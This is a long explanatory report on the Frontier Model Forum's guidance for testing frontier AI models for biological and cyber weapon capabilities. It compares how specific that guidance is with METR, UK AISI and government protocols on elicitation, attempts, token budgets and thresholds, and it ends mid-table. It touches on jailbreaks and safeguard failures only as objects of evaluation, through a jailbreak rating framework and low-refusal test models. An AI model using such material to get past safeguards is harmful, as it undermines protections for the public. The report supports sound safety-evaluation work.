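# The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on testing AI capabilities, and how much detail its members share

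## What the Forum is and what it publishes

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Through the Forum they publish guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Since March 2025 they have also had an agreement to exchange safety information privately with one another.

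The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The Forum focuses on large risks to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

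### Members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Anthropic published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they offered to support government initiatives such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, and to build on the work of existing groups, including the Partnership on AI and MLCommons. That October they named an executive director, Chris Meserole, who still holds the post. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum said at the time that both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development.

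The criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page go further, requiring a member to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. A member must give evidence of safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and of support for AI safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also take part in the Forum's workshops and help pay for its work for at least three years. Every member has therefore had to give the Forum some account of how it checks its models, though the criteria set no required level of detail.

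For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model in wide use for at least twelve months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore qualify even if its model is not the best currently available. The Forum says it kept the definition broad so that more companies could contribute.

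The membership appears unchanged as of December 2026. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, named the same six firms to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, and the Forum's list of announcements, as it stood in September, shows no firm joining or leaving after Amazon and Meta joined. In November, the Forum released a document with supporting statements from executives at five members but none from Meta. This is only weak evidence that Meta has left, and the Forum has not announced a departure.

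### Money and governance

The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Organisations with this status may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told the subcommittee that the testimony would not include arguments for particular policy measures.

Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If fees supplied all of the 2025 revenue, member firms paid an average of about $500,000 each that year. Programmes took 55% of spending in one of those years and 61% in the other. Research grants come from the separate AI Safety Fund, a $12 million scheme that the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors contributed to. The Forum took over managing the fund in 2025, after the institute that had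 run it began to wind down.

An operating board of member representatives oversees the executive director. The annual report lists six board members, one from each firm, most of whom work in policy, public affairs or responsible AI. Readers can infer little from this about who writes the technical guidance, because the Forum also convenes working groups of specialists. In its biology group, for instance, experts from inside and outside the companies met every two months, and their discussions informed three Forum papers.

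The Frontier Model Forum originally planned to give outsiders a more formal role. In *Our purpose*, an early statement of plans, the founders promised to set up an advisory board within months, drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In the 2024 version of its *Our mission* page, the Forum still promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the field. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence, and it now describes only a board filled by its members.

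The Forum cannot make anyone follow its guidance. Three of its members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a separate body that might go further. OpenAI confirmed the joint work in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The new body would be modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), citing press reports, writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, but that its enforcement powers remain undefined. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

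### Publications

The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs, which are short papers on a single topic, and longer technical reports. It began the technical report series in April 2025 to explain how companies can put their safety policies into practice. It also submits public comments to US government consultations. On 10 September 2026 it listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, five public comments, one research update and one piece of congressional testimony, as well as news posts.

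Going by their titles, six of the briefs and two of the reports are about testing:

| Date | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | *What is Red Teaming?* | Issue brief |
| 31 July 2024 | *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| 20 December 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| 20 December 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
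| 18 March 2025 | *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| 22 April 2025 | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Technical report |
| 4 August 2025 | *Third-Party Assessments* | Technical report |
| 7 July 2026 | *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* | Issue brief |

"Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. Counting by title slightly undercounts the papers that discuss testing, because the Forum also covers it in papers on related subjects, such as its three 2025 publications on thresholds and its February 2026 report on cyber risks. One of its public comments, from September 2025, is about a draft US standard for testing and evaluation.

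Six of the eight appeared between July 2024 and August 2025, and models have advanced since. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Once a model completes every task in a test, the test can't measure how much more the model can do, so general advice on method may stay useful longer than any particular set of questions.

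The Frontier Model Forum's newest publication, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, instead presents a scoring scheme for jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Ferreira (2026) covered it on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. An assessor scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover, then combines the scores. The scheme grades failures of safeguards, not the model's underlying capabilities. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

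Members share other material only with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes the March 2025 agreement, under which they exchange information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from attackers and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

### The vocabulary of testing

The Frontier Model Forum's central term is *frontier capability assessment*, which it defines as a procedure for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. The assessment is concerned with what a model can do rather than what it is likely to do in ordinary use.

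The answer depends on how hard the parent tries. The toddler may fail at first because the handle is too high, then succeed with a stool and a whole afternoon. Testers make a similar effort with a model through *elicitation*, which means drawing out the most it can do with better prompts, access to tools, extra computation or further training. *Under-elicitation* means testing so weakly that the score understates the model's ability, as when the parent watches for one minute before bedtime and decides that the cupboard needs no lock. A low score can come from a weak test or a harmless model, and readers can't tell which unless they know how the testers ran the test.

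Some tests, called *uplift studies*, instead compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. For example, if twenty people each try to assemble a wardrobe and only half have the instructions, the uplift from the instructions is how many more people succeed with them than without. In safety work, the task might be planning a laboratory procedure, with a model in place of the instructions.

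Companies run these tests partly because their own policies call for them. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must add safeguards or take other action. By the time the Frontier Model Forum published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member had published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Developers describe the testing of each model in a separate *model report*, also called a system card or model card.

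One reason to withhold information is an *information hazard*, the risk that true information causes harm once it spreads. The Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts about bacterial weapons, meant for testing models. The Forum said in its annual report that the release of the prompts was waiting on an information hazard review. The fund also supported a test with 322 questions on practical virology, which is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

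*Competitively sensitive information* is information about a firm's plans, costs or products that could help rivals coordinate if they exchanged it. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts such exchanges. For example, two competing bakers may share tips on oven safety, but they risk breaking the law if they tell each other what they will charge for bread next month. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under competition law.

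### The missing detail

In this report, a text, such as the Forum's guidance, is *specific* to the extent that it gives an outsider what they need to repeat a test or check its result. For a capability assessment, that includes the tasks, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the amount of computation, and the score that would count as crossing a threshold.

The members run such tests on their own models and have to decide all of these details each time. Yet the guidance they publish through the Forum mostly names methods and seldom gives the settings, budgets or thresholds, so a reader could not repeat any of the tests from it. This is odd for an organisation with a mandate to spread good practice, and odder given that Meserole told Congress that one reason for joining the Forum was the need for trusted channels to carry information about AI capabilities and risks from the industry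 to the public.

There are four possible explanations. A full description of a test for dangerous knowledge might give the reader some of that knowledge. Six competitors may fear that exchanging or jointly publishing details of their products and plans would break antitrust law. A company may regard its method for getting the most out of a model as a commercial secret. And a text that several firms draft together may contain only what they already agree on. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), members were still developing standard methods for assessing capabilities.

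## What the guidance tells a developer to do

In 2024, Forum members began writing joint advice on how to design and run safety tests, and they added longer and more technical papers over the next two years. A developer can learn a good deal from these papers about which kinds of test exist and what each can show, but much less about which results should cause concern.

### The 2024 briefs

The series opened in July 2024 with the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member firms. It gives five pieces of advice on testing and one on disclosure. Testers should consult specialists in the relevant field. They should test the finished product as well as the model inside it, because the product often has extra safeguards. They should consider measuring *marginal risk*, the danger a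 model adds beyond what people could already find with a web search. They should phrase requests in several ways, since a small change in wording can shift a score considerably. Finally, they should test ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse.

A developer could use this as a checklist but would have to guess how many phrasings are enough. The Forum called the advice preliminary and promised more depth later.

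The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, sorts tests by method and by purpose. The methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with standard scoring), red teaming, and controlled trials with human participants. The categories based on purpose include *maximal capability evaluations*, which measure the most a model can do before its developer adds safeguards; *safeguard evaluations*, which measure what a user can still get out of the model afterwards; and uplift studies.

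The taxonomy also covers when to test. A developer should usually test a model's maximum capability after training it to follow instructions but before adding safeguards. It should test the safeguards once they are in place, and again whenever it trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. The Forum ended the taxonomy by saying it hoped to publish briefs soon on the "depth and frequency of testing", but its publications list had no brief with such a title by September 2026.

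### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025 as the first in a series of technical reports, gives the fullest general account of how to test capabilities. When it announced the series, the Forum promised "detailed insight" into how companies put their safety frameworks into practice. It also argued that if companies did so in similar ways, outsiders could meaningfully compare their assurances about their models.

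Testing starts with *threat modelling*, in which a developer and outside specialists work out who might cause severe harm, what steps they would take, and where a model could help. The developer can then choose from three kinds of assessment.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one the developer has already tested. The developer runs both models on the same benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum names several that were common in 2025, including LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research, and SWE-bench, which tests fixing faults in real software. The developer should prompt both models in the same way, check that the test questions were not in the training data, and make sure that a low score reflects inability rather than a refusal to answer.

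The developer can call the new model's risk acceptable if the model is less capable than an earlier one that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as an earlier one that needed particular safeguards and the new model will get the same ones. Both conclusions depend on the developer's assessment of the earlier model, so a mistake there carries over to the new one.

The Forum admits that benchmark testing has several other weaknesses. Benchmark scores are often only indirectly connected to real harm, and developers often do too little to check that a benchmark measures what it should. Models can become too capable for a benchmark to measure. Two companies may run and score the same benchmark differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A model can also gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, without scoring higher on the old tests. In that case,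 the Forum wants specialists to consider whether the new ability changes the risk.

A *bottleneck assessment* tests a model for a particular skill that experts think most would-be attackers lack. Someone with flour, an oven and a recipe may still fail to make bread because they can't tell when the dough is ready. A bottleneck test for bread would check whether the model can teach them that. The Frontier Model Forum's example for biological weapons is laboratory skills.

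The developer needs the experts' account of the obstacle, a test of the skill and human scores for comparison. The test can be a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or sometimes a controlled trial. If novices using the model still do much worse than experts, the developer can conclude that the obstacle remains and that the risk is low enough even without safeguards. The Forum points out that this assumes people well below expert level can't do unacceptable harm. Doing well on the test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since other obstacles may remain. If the model gets past every obstacle the experts can identify, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or test further.

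The main danger is that the experts pick the wrong obstacle to test. A model that is bad at devising new biological threats might still help an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models that would each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at practical details. Even a correct result can become outdated, because a model that fails with today's tools may pass with tools released next year.

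A *threat simulation assessment* runs through a large part of an attack scenario in safe conditions. For example, two groups of novices might attempt a series of laboratory steps, one group with the model and the other without it. Comparing the groups' results measures uplift directly. For attacks that a model might carry out by itself, the team can put the model in an isolated computer network and see how far it gets through the attack.

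This lets a developer conclude that the risk is low without guessing which skill is the obstacle. If the model does help, the developer can use the result to estimate the danger and judge whether its planned safeguards are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the uplift with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to try and their chance of success in real conditions. In the simplest version, the developer multiplies these numbers. Suppose 1,000 people could attempt an attack, one in 500 of them would try, and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 0.02 to 0.06. A trial can help estimate the chance of success, but the developer has to get the other two numbers from other sources. The Forum says there is no agreed method for such estimates.

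A trial can overstate the danger because it provides a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker might struggle to get. It can also understate the danger, because a small trial may miss a real effect and a slightly different scenario might have given the model more chance to help. Legal and safety limits usually force testers to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps. These studies are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them occasionally to check the general level of risk, instead of for every new model.

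### One model through the sequence

The Forum presents the three assessments as a sequence, though it says developers often run them in parallel or in a different order. Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron 2 and wants to know whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company already sells Heron 1, which it judged safe without special safeguards. A dagger (†) marks each choice that the guidance leaves to the company.

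The company first checks whether Heron 2 needs an assessment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers may exempt models trained with less computation than a threshold they set themselves.† Heron 2, the company's next flagship, is well above the threshold.

Over three days, the testing team runs both models on two biology benchmarks of its choice.† Heron 1 averages 54% and Heron 2 averages 63%. If Heron 2 had scored lower, the company could have stopped there. A modest gain may still be acceptable if the new model is far from the capability threshold, so the company has to estimate that distance.† It may also decide in advance how large a gain will trigger deeper testing.† This company chose five points, so Heron 2 goes on to a bottleneck assessment.

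The company's advisers think that most novices would fail for lack of laboratory skill.† The team puts together 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures† and decides how much effort to spend drawing out Heron 2's best answers.† Virologists average 60% on the questions, and novices using Heron 2 average 52%. The Forum accepts a result "well below expert level" as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The company has to decide whether an eight-point gap qualifies,† and it concludes that the gap is too small. It can now add safeguards as a precaution or run a threat simulation,† and it chooses the simulation.

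The company recruits 40 novices,† picks a harmless procedure to stand in for the dangerous one,† and gives half the novices access to Heron 2. Nine of the 20 with access succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but with such small groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +49 points. Heron 2 might not help at all, or it might almost triple a novice's chance of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 25% to 45%, the company would need about 90 people in each group. The Forum recommends "sufficient sample sizes" but doesn't give any numbers.

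Someone then has to decide whether this result is concerning enough to require safeguards.† The Forum says that companies may want to separate the people who run the tests from those who make the final decision, and that the latter typically have the authority to stop a release. Each company chooses its own decision-makers.†

The company has made 13 choices, and the Forum gives no number for any of them. Another company with the same benchmark scores could have set its trigger at ten points, stopped after three days, and followed the guidance just as closely. A reader who knew only that both companies had followed the guidance couldn't tell that one had tested its model much more thoroughly, though the series was supposed to make that kind of comparison possible.

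Some of this freedom is sensible. A fixed list of benchmarks would soon be out of date, and a company that improves its models in small steps may need less testing at each step than one that makes large jumps. But the Forum could have published example values and the reasons for them without requiring anyone to adopt them. Instead, it reminds developers in each of the report's five sections on implementation that they may adapt the approaches to their own circumstances.

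### Durations and thresholds

Most of the concrete figures in the April 2025 report are about time. The Frontier Model Forum says that relative assessments take days because they are mostly automated. A bottleneck assessment of a model close to a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the model, or longer if the first findings need more investigation. The Forum gives no duration for a threat simulation, and no budget or minimum number of attempts for any of the three.

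It also discusses *preregistration*, in which testers write down their questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before they start. This would stop the company that made Heron 2 from moving its trigger from five points to ten after seeing the scores. The Forum says some developers may preregister their tests at times, but that doing so can be undesirable because testers often discover faults in a test only while running it. A company could still correct such faults if it recorded each change and the reason for it.

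At the end of the report, the Forum acknowledges that it gives no detailed guidance on how to decide when a capability is concerning enough to require safeguards or other limits, and leaves this to future work.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, found that members' frameworks used slight variations on the same threshold. The threshold is whether a model could help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other resources could. The brief lists five kinds of task to test, from generating ideas to autonomous research, and gives each company's threshold in a table.

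According to the table, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI used the tools available in 2021. If ordinary tools improved between those years, the same model would show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question. It also noted that every company described the level of uplift with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers had to judge for themselves what the word meant.

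In its June 2025 report on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum described two kinds that work in sequence. The first is the capability threshold, and the second determines whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to release the model or continue training it. The Forum explained this structure clearly but left methods for evaluating specific risks to separate reports. It had described the tests in April and postponed the question of thresholds, but in June it still gave developers no guidance on which score on which test should count as crossing a threshold.

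### The 2026 papers

In February 2026, after a general report in April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published its first technical report on applying safety frameworks to a single kind of risk, cyberattacks. The 2026 report describes five types of test and gives weaknesses for three of them. For example, some exercises use realistic simulated networks that have no defenders, so a model may do better there than it would against a company whose security staff are watching.

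The Frontier Model Forum also printed members' cyber thresholds side by side, as it had for biology, and listed five tasks that could indicate that a model is near a threshold. The tasks range from helping to plan an attack to attacking a well-defended target without human help. An appendix lists more than 40 public documents about cyber tests and the method used in each, but the Forum itself gives no prompts, numbers of attempts or passing scores.

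The most revealing addition is a table of nine cyber benchmarks and the members that cite them. Seven are cited by only one member each. The exceptions are Cybench, which Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite, and SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite. Microsoft cites only SecBench, which no other member cites. The companies may run tests that they don't cite, so the real overlap could be greater. But an outsider couldn't use this table to compare all six companies on any one benchmark. Anthropic's Mythos has since completed Cybench, one of the two shared benchmarks.

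The Forum also did not settle the questions it had left open for biology nine months earlier. It repeated, word for word, that "it remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and it said again that agreeing on the meaning of "significant" uplift might be useful. Several members' cyber thresholds refer to well-protected targets, but the Forum reported limited agreement on what counts as well protected.

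The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, is more precise about reporting results than about obtaining them. Members point out that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. They propose three tiers: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for some others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little available text. They recommend that developers choose languages for the top tier by criteria such as the number of speakers and the presence of likely attackers. The brief doesn't assign specific languages to the tiers or suggest how many each should contain.

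The Forum's guidance asks developers to break their results down by language, type of harm, method of eliciting answers and disagreement between raters, instead of giving a single score. It also asks them to check automated graders separately in each language. The evidence comes from a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which more than 6,000 prompts were translated into ten languages. The automated grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A developer that followed this advice would give readers much more to check, but the Forum doesn't say how closely an automated grader must agree with the experts before a developer can rely on it. The Forum lists its proposal for standard disclosure sheets, which would describe the threat and the baseline behind each test, as future work.

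Later that month, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) returned to more general advice. It recommends testing AI agents together with the specialised biology software they can operate, since the combination may have abilities that neither has alone. It suggests areas to examine, such as how well an agent selects tools and carries out multi-step work, but gives no test settings or thresholds.

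The Frontier Model Forum's papers became more specific in places, mostly by collecting what members had already published and describing how to report results. The Forum went further in November 2026 with its scoring method for cyber jailbreaks, but the method does not specify how to set a capability threshold.

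## What the guidance says about elicitation, and what it omits

The Frontier Model Forum gives its main advice on elicitation, the work of getting good answers out of a model, in section 3.2 of its April 2025 technical report, as part of its guidance on bottleneck assessments. The invented company that made Heron 2 found that novices using the model averaged 52% on a test of laboratory skills, eight points below virologists. That score depended partly on elicitation. With better prompts or a larger computing budget, the testers might have measured 62% and concluded that a lack of laboratory skill would no longer stop a novice.

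### The Forum's advice

The Forum wants developers to find out what a model could do for different kinds of attacker. Developers' effort should match what those attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. Someone with little money or skill might rely on free tools and well-known jailbreaks, while a sophisticated group might be able to remove the model's safety restrictions. If a new model is only slightly better than the last one, the developer may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate how much elicitation would raise the new model's score. After a big jump in ability, the developer may need to run many more experiments.

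A company could put numbers on this principle by deciding, for example, that it is worried about a biology graduate with $5,000 and three months to spare, and setting its testing effort to match. The Forum gives no such profile, even as an illustration. A company that expects poor attackers can therefore justify spending much less on testing than one that expects rich attackers.

Testers should also work closely with the teams that do the model's final training, to learn what the model can do and how to elicit those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum mentions several techniques that outsiders already use, including systematic prompting, extra computation while the model works on an answer, and *scaffolding*, software that lets a model call tools and carry out a task in many steps. Testers have to judge which of these a relevant attacker could use.

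A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. The Forum therefore suggests keeping versions for testing that refuse less often and possibly have extra training in the capability of concern. It reasons that even people with modest resources can get past a standard model's refusals, so a test of the standard model would understate what they could get from it. The Forum doesn't indicate how far refusals should fall or how much extra training is enough.

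When a model fails a task, testers should find out why. The cause may be something an attacker could easily fix, such as a bad prompt or a broken tool, or a weakness that only some attackers could get around. If a model fails to diagnose a spoiled cell culture because the software made the photograph too small to read, testers still don't know whether the model has the skill. The Forum adds that very uneven scores on similar tasks may point to a fault in the test.

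Because elicitation techniques keep improving after a model's release, the Forum advises developers to leave a margin or to treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time. It does not specify how large the margin should be or how long the assessment should remain valid. The Forum also advises developers to test the model they plan to release, or a very similar one. Some companies are trying to test an earlier snapshot and then use automated checks to confirm that later training has not changed the model much, but the Forum does not yet consider these methods reliable.

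A team that ignored this advice could easily fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. But each step requires a quantity that the Forum doesn't specify, and some of those quantities have a large effect on the result.

### How far the settings can move a score

Consider an invented model that completes a dangerous task with probability p on any single attempt. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

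1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. If the developer's capability threshold is a 20% success rate, the model stays below it with four attempts (about 19%) and crosses it with five (about 23%). Two companies could test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions because one allowed an extra attempt.

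Real attempts are often not independent. If a model always solves five tasks out of 100 and can never solve the other 95, its average is also 5%, but its score is still 5% after ten attempts per task. To distinguish the two cases, a reader needs either the results for each task or the score at several numbers of attempts.

An attacker who makes ten attempts also has to recognise the one that worked. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much this feedback matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge. The extra submissions raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and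 by about 9 points when they didn't.

Computation can matter even more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' *time horizons* on narrow cyber tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI compared a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task with a limit of 50 million. For the most advanced models, the higher limit raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A company with a threshold of eight hours, a working day, would have cleared such a model at the lower limit but not at the higher one.

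The smaller budget also made progress look slower. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. AISI's explanation is that long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, and newer models make better use of a large budget. One of its simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

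Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks and compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
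| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. Gains on the two computing benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, even a budget about 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. A budget that is too small for a cyber test may therefore be ample for a test of medical advice, so a developer can't safely copy a budget from one to the other. The developer can instead raise the budget until the score stops improving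 and publish the whole curve, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

Cost is a weak reason to avoid large token budgets in cyber tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint experiment with the security company Irregular, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful attempts until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

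Irregular also proposed a measure, *cost per success*, that could make the Forum's advice about realistic attackers more concrete. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 100 attempts cost $2 each and one succeeds, a success costs $200. If a larger budget per attempt raises the cost to $10 each but 20 of the 100 succeed, a success costs $50. A developer could compare the lowest figure it finds with the amount an attacker could afford. The developer would still have to guess the attacker's budget, but it could publish the guess so that outsiders could question it.

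### A test of specificity

To repeat an elicitation result, a second team would need to know which version of the model the first team tested, which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had at each task and how much computation it could spend on each one. The second team would also need to know how much work went into the prompts, whether the first team trained the model further, what rule ended the attempts and how they were scored. To check the conclusion as well as the score, it would need to know the margin the first team left for later improvements in technique.

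We can check a piece of guidance against these nine items. An item is *specified* if the guidance gives a value or a rule that produces one, *named* if the guidance mentions it without a value, and *absent* if it does neither. The Frontier Model Forum names eight of the nine items, specifies none, and leaves out the stopping rule. Two of the eight, repeated runs and scoring criteria, appear only in parts of the Forum's report outside section 3.2.

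Naming an item such as "scaffolding" can leave a lot unspecified, because the word covers very different kinds of software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models with general-purpose scaffolds. The companies' agents had much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists during long tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, named the model and agent in each pairing. It also described its changes to the software, such as adding messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left. With those details, which the word "scaffolding" alone doesn't provide, another team could set up the same agents.

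In March 2024, more than a year before the Forum's report, METR published much more specific guidance. Its example protocol, version 0.1, tests whether a model could carry out seriously harmful tasks by itself (METR, 2024). METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the tests in about a month with a few million dollars.

The testers improve the model's prompts, scaffolding and training on one set of tasks, then measure its performance on another. For each task, they budget at least twice as much for computation as a person's labour would cost. If an engineer would charge $800, the model gets at least $1,600. After running every task once, the testers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the score. If the interval includes the threshold, they can keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below it, with a statistical correction for choosing when to stop. Unless the whole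 interval is below the threshold, they must treat the model as having crossed it.

The protocol also has a formula for scoring. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, and each level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. The testers average the model's success rates within each level and add the averages together to get L. They then convert L into a time horizon in hours:

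H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and fails everything above them. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives the model a horizon of about 1.7 hours. AISI calculates its 80% horizon differently and uses different tasks, so readers can't compare the two figures directly.

METR was less definite about what a score means for safety. It thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if its developer scaled it up by as much as four times. Above one hour, METR had no thresholds it felt able to defend. It told developers to adjust scores for future improvements in elicitation but didn't say by how much.

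METR also gives no number for prompt development. It considers elicitation inadequate if another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score. An outside team could check this by trying to improve the score, whereas the Forum offers no comparable test. METR also asks someone to read the record of every run that fell short of a perfect score and work out why, while the Forum recommends investigating failures but doesn't say how many. The marks in the table below apply only to METR's protocol. METR sets out fuller criteria in separate elicitation guidelines, which the Forum lists among its sources.

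### What public bodies publish

AISI's Science of Evaluations team developed an elicitation checklist to make different teams' experiments easier to reproduce and compare. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI's undated summary of the checklist, recommends setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting failures as well as successes. It covers prompts, scaffolds and tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, and notes that attackers differ in skill and access to computation. The summary gives no figures for attempts or computing budgets. The full checklist may be more specific, so the table marks missing items as "not in summary" instead of absent.

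More recent guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and regional authorities that includes the UK, the US and the European Union. Its July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for outside organisations that run tests with automatic scoring. The guide doesn't cover uplift studies, building new tests or interpreting results, and it leaves most questions about AI agents to other documents.

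The network gives numbers for one part of elicitation. Testers should explore with 2 to 5 questions, use 70–80% of the questions to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, so that they don't tune a prompt to the questions used for that score. With 200 questions, testers might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. A model that scored 52% on those 46 questions would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the testers might want more questions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

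| What a second team needs | Frontier Model Forum, April 2025 | METR protocol, March 2024 | AISI summary, undated | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Named | Absent | Not in summary | Named |
| Tools | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Number of attempts | Named | Specified | Named | Named |
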